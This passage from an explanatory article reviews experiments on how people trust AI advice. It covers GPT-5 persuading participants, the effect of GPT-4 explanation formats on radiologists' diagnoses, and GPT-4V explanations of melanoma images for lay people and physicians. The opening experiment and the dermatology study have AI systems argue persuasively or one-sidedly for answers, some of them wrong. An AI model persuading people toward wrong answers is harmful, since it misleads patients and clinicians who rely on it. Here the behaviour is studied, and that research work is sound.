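The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. In the first conversation, before participants had seen how accurate their adviser was, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, and human advisers persuaded 50%. After four correct answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. After two correct and two wrong answers, it persuaded 55%. Trust in the AI started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes, so designers can't assume that new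 users will be cautious before they have seen the AI prove reliable.

The assistants in these experiments were trying to persuade people, whereas an ordinary assistant usually gives wrong answers by mistake. The five conversations also took place in one session, with immediate and certain feedback. Users of real products may get better evidence over months of use, or much worse evidence if nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

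When the right answer later becomes known, a designer can show it to users. The shop that routes complaints could show its staff which complaints the model sent to the wrong team. A single accuracy score might only raise or lower their trust in every answer. Separate scores for refunds, deliveries and wrong charges would show them where the model tends to fail, so they could check those complaints more carefully.

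## Explanation formats for clinicians and lay readers in medicine

Readers can check a step in an explanation only against something they know or can look up, so the same explanation may affect a specialist and a patient differently. Suppose a model explains that a dark spot is probably melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, because its border is irregular. A dermatologist who has seen the borders of thousands of spots can judge whether this one is unusual, while a patient who sees that it isn't perfectly smooth may take this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

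### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanation formats on 101 American radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a collection of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

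One group of 24 radiologists worked without a language model. The others saw output from GPT-4, with its errors left in, in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis, with no explanation or a brief one that mostly repeated the case description (24 radiologists)
- the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis (23 radiologists)

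For the ranked format, "GPT-4's diagnosis" in the table means the first diagnosis on the list. Where a cell gives a range, one end is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the other for cases where it was wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
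| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning was significantly better than working alone (p = 0.001). It was also 7.2 points better than the single diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than the ranked list (p = 0.004).

The table also allows a rough estimate of each group's accuracy. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 in about 74% of all cases, so their accuracy was at least that high. It was below 80%, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group. Subtracting the differences between the groups' gains from this range gives an accuracy of about 67% to 73% with a single diagnosis, 64% to 70% with the list and 62% to 68% without GPT-4.

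### Whether the steps exposed GPT-4's errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table supports this when the steps are compared with a ranked list, but not when they are compared with a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model showed its steps as when it gave only the diagnosis.

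The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a single diagnosis came from cases in which GPT-4 was right. Radiologists gave its correct diagnosis in about 74% of all cases with step-by-step reasoning and about 67% with a single diagnosis, which accounts for the whole 7-point difference in accuracy. Some of this difference, up to 5 points, arose because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with a single diagnosis.

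The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. In a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. On those cases, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without GPT-4. These high scores suggest the remaining cases were mostly easy, so step-by-step reasoning could still help on harder ones.

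Physicians who saw the ranked list did badly when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage physicians from thinking of a sixth. This fits the four cases in which the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but in three others it was second, so the order may have misled physicians. GPT-4's first choice was also wrong more often with the list (seven cases) than with step-by-step reasoning (four), and the extra mistakes may have been more plausible.

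The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189, so length doesn't explain the difference between the two formats. Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which was best.

### Steps that a specialist can check

One diagnosis in the experiment was superior mesenteric artery syndrome, in which an artery squeezes part of the bowel and blocks it. Step-by-step reasoning might mention a swollen stomach, a narrowing where the artery crosses the bowel, and no visible tumour. A radiologist can check each of these on the scan. A radiologist given only the name of the syndrome would have to work out what to look for, and might reject a correct diagnosis because they had not considered it.

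This would explain why the steps led radiologists to accept more correct diagnoses. It could also explain why written reasoning helped with images here but not with the visual puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, since radiologists routinely describe scans in words.

The pattern was similar for general radiologists and for specialists working on cases in their own field. Compared with working alone, specialists gained 13.0 points with step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.003) and 3.7 points with the list (p = 0.35). The experiment included only radiologists, so it didn't test whether the same steps would help someone who can't read a scan.

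### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both lay people and clinicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department.

The 623 lay participants each saw 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Beforehand, they learned the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The images came from a pool divided evenly between melanomas and moles, and between lighter and darker skin. An image classifier also gave its diagnosis, which was right for 10 of the 12 photographs. Participants saw this diagnosis in one of four forms:

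- with only a confidence score
- with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it
- with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images

A classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers prompted GPT-4V to explain it, whether it was right or wrong. Each explanation was therefore a one-sided justification written after the diagnosis.

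Accuracy averaged 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much each form of support changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Support | All images | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

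Compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore made people more likely to follow the AI, but no better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is modest (p = 0.035), and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the four forms.

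The written explanation had the highest average because the AI was right five times out of six. At that rate, the diagnosis alone would be a better choice only if accepting a wrong diagnosis did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But the harm depends on which mistake a person makes. Mistaking a mole for melanoma may cause worry and an unnecessary appointment, while mistaking melanoma for a mole may delay cancer treatment. The AI mainly prevented the less serious mistake, since it raised accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas.

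An explanation can persuade people even when they try to check it. GPT-4V wrongly called one mole a melanoma, explaining that the shape of one half didn't match the other. The mole was somewhat uneven, and participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign. They could confirm the description but didn't know how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. They acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound confident.

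The researchers suggest that similar images may suit the public better because they encourage comparison. Their results give little support for this, since similar images also reduced accuracy more than the diagnosis alone did when the AI was wrong. All three images had the same diagnosis as the AI's answer, so participants could not learn from them that harmless moles can look much the same. A set that included both moles and melanomas would be a fairer test.

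### Primary care physicians and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, which showed a wider range of skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of images, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation. Their performance improved by 25.8 points with the diagnosis and confidence alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Explanations likewise gave no clear benefit to people who already knew the answer in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, although most of the physicians in Zewe's report did not already know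 the diagnosis.

When the AI was wrong, no form of support changed physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice because they checked it against a diagnosis they already had in mind, whereas lay people used the explanation to form their opinion.

This explanation is plausible, but unchanged accuracy is weak evidence for it. Physicians who were right about one time in nine could not lose much accuracy. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score as one who ignored the AI. Lay people had only two options and started at about 70% accuracy, so following a wrong answer lowered their scores much more.

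Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students avoids the difference in tasks, because both groups diagnosed the same kinds of image. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images the AI also got right (p = 0.037). But the label also fits a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer. Counting how often each group typed the AI's wrong diagnosis would separate deference from lack of knowledge.

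The physicians' confidence also suggests that they used the explanations differently from lay people. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). For lay people, written explanations made this match worse when the AI was wrong. Written explanations may therefore help physicians recognise when to ask a dermatologist, even when they don't improve the physicians' own diagnoses.

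Physicians may be more likely to defer to the AI if they see its answer before forming their own. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people, and final accuracy didn't differ reliably between the two orders. In contrast, an earlier trial cited by Spitzer and colleagues found that diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy only if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

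### Experts who followed wrong advice

Other experiments show that medical training often fails to protect people from wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with a language model. When the model contradicted an answer they had got right, they kept their answer only 65% of the time. They kept it much less often if the model's advice had a supporting citation. However, cited and uncited answers belonged to different questions and the format was not randomised, so the questions may explain part of the effect.

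*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a clearer test of the effect of experience by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
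|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but they were still 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Some of this gap may be because right suggestions helped them. The experiment did not compare explanation formats, so it can't show whether visible reasoning would have narrowed the gap.

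Expertise also helps less in cases that experts find hard, because a physician who is unsure of the right treatment has less to check an explanation against. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 228 physicians on cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Without AI advice, they chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions.

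Explanations can also reassure experts without improving their decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested an AI that pointed out features dermatologists use themselves. Compared with AI support without explanations, the explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but they don't necessarily help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

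### From selected cases to patients

The radiology experiment ran in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and the dermatology data date from 2024. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that ranked lists may become more suitable as models improve. But radiologists also accepted fewer correct diagnoses with the list than with the other formats, so a more accurate model alone wouldn't make the list the best choice.

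Both studies used selected cases. Spitzer and colleagues left out cases their panel considered too easy or too difficult. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw only a photograph, without the patient's history or a physical examination. A history or examination could expose a wrong explanation, for example if a rash appeared long before its supposed cause.

Radiologists in the experiment also had unlimited time for each case. Reading 189 words of reasoning takes most of a minute, and a radiologist with a full day of scans might read only the final diagnosis. The step-by-step format would then lose whatever benefit came from checking the steps.

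Neither study measured patient outcomes. Spitzer and colleagues counted an incomplete diagnosis, such as a blocked stomach outlet with no cause given, as wrong in their main analysis, although it might lead a doctor to order the right test. A trial in routine care would need to randomise the explanation format and record delayed treatments, unnecessary biopsies and the time clinicians spend on each case.
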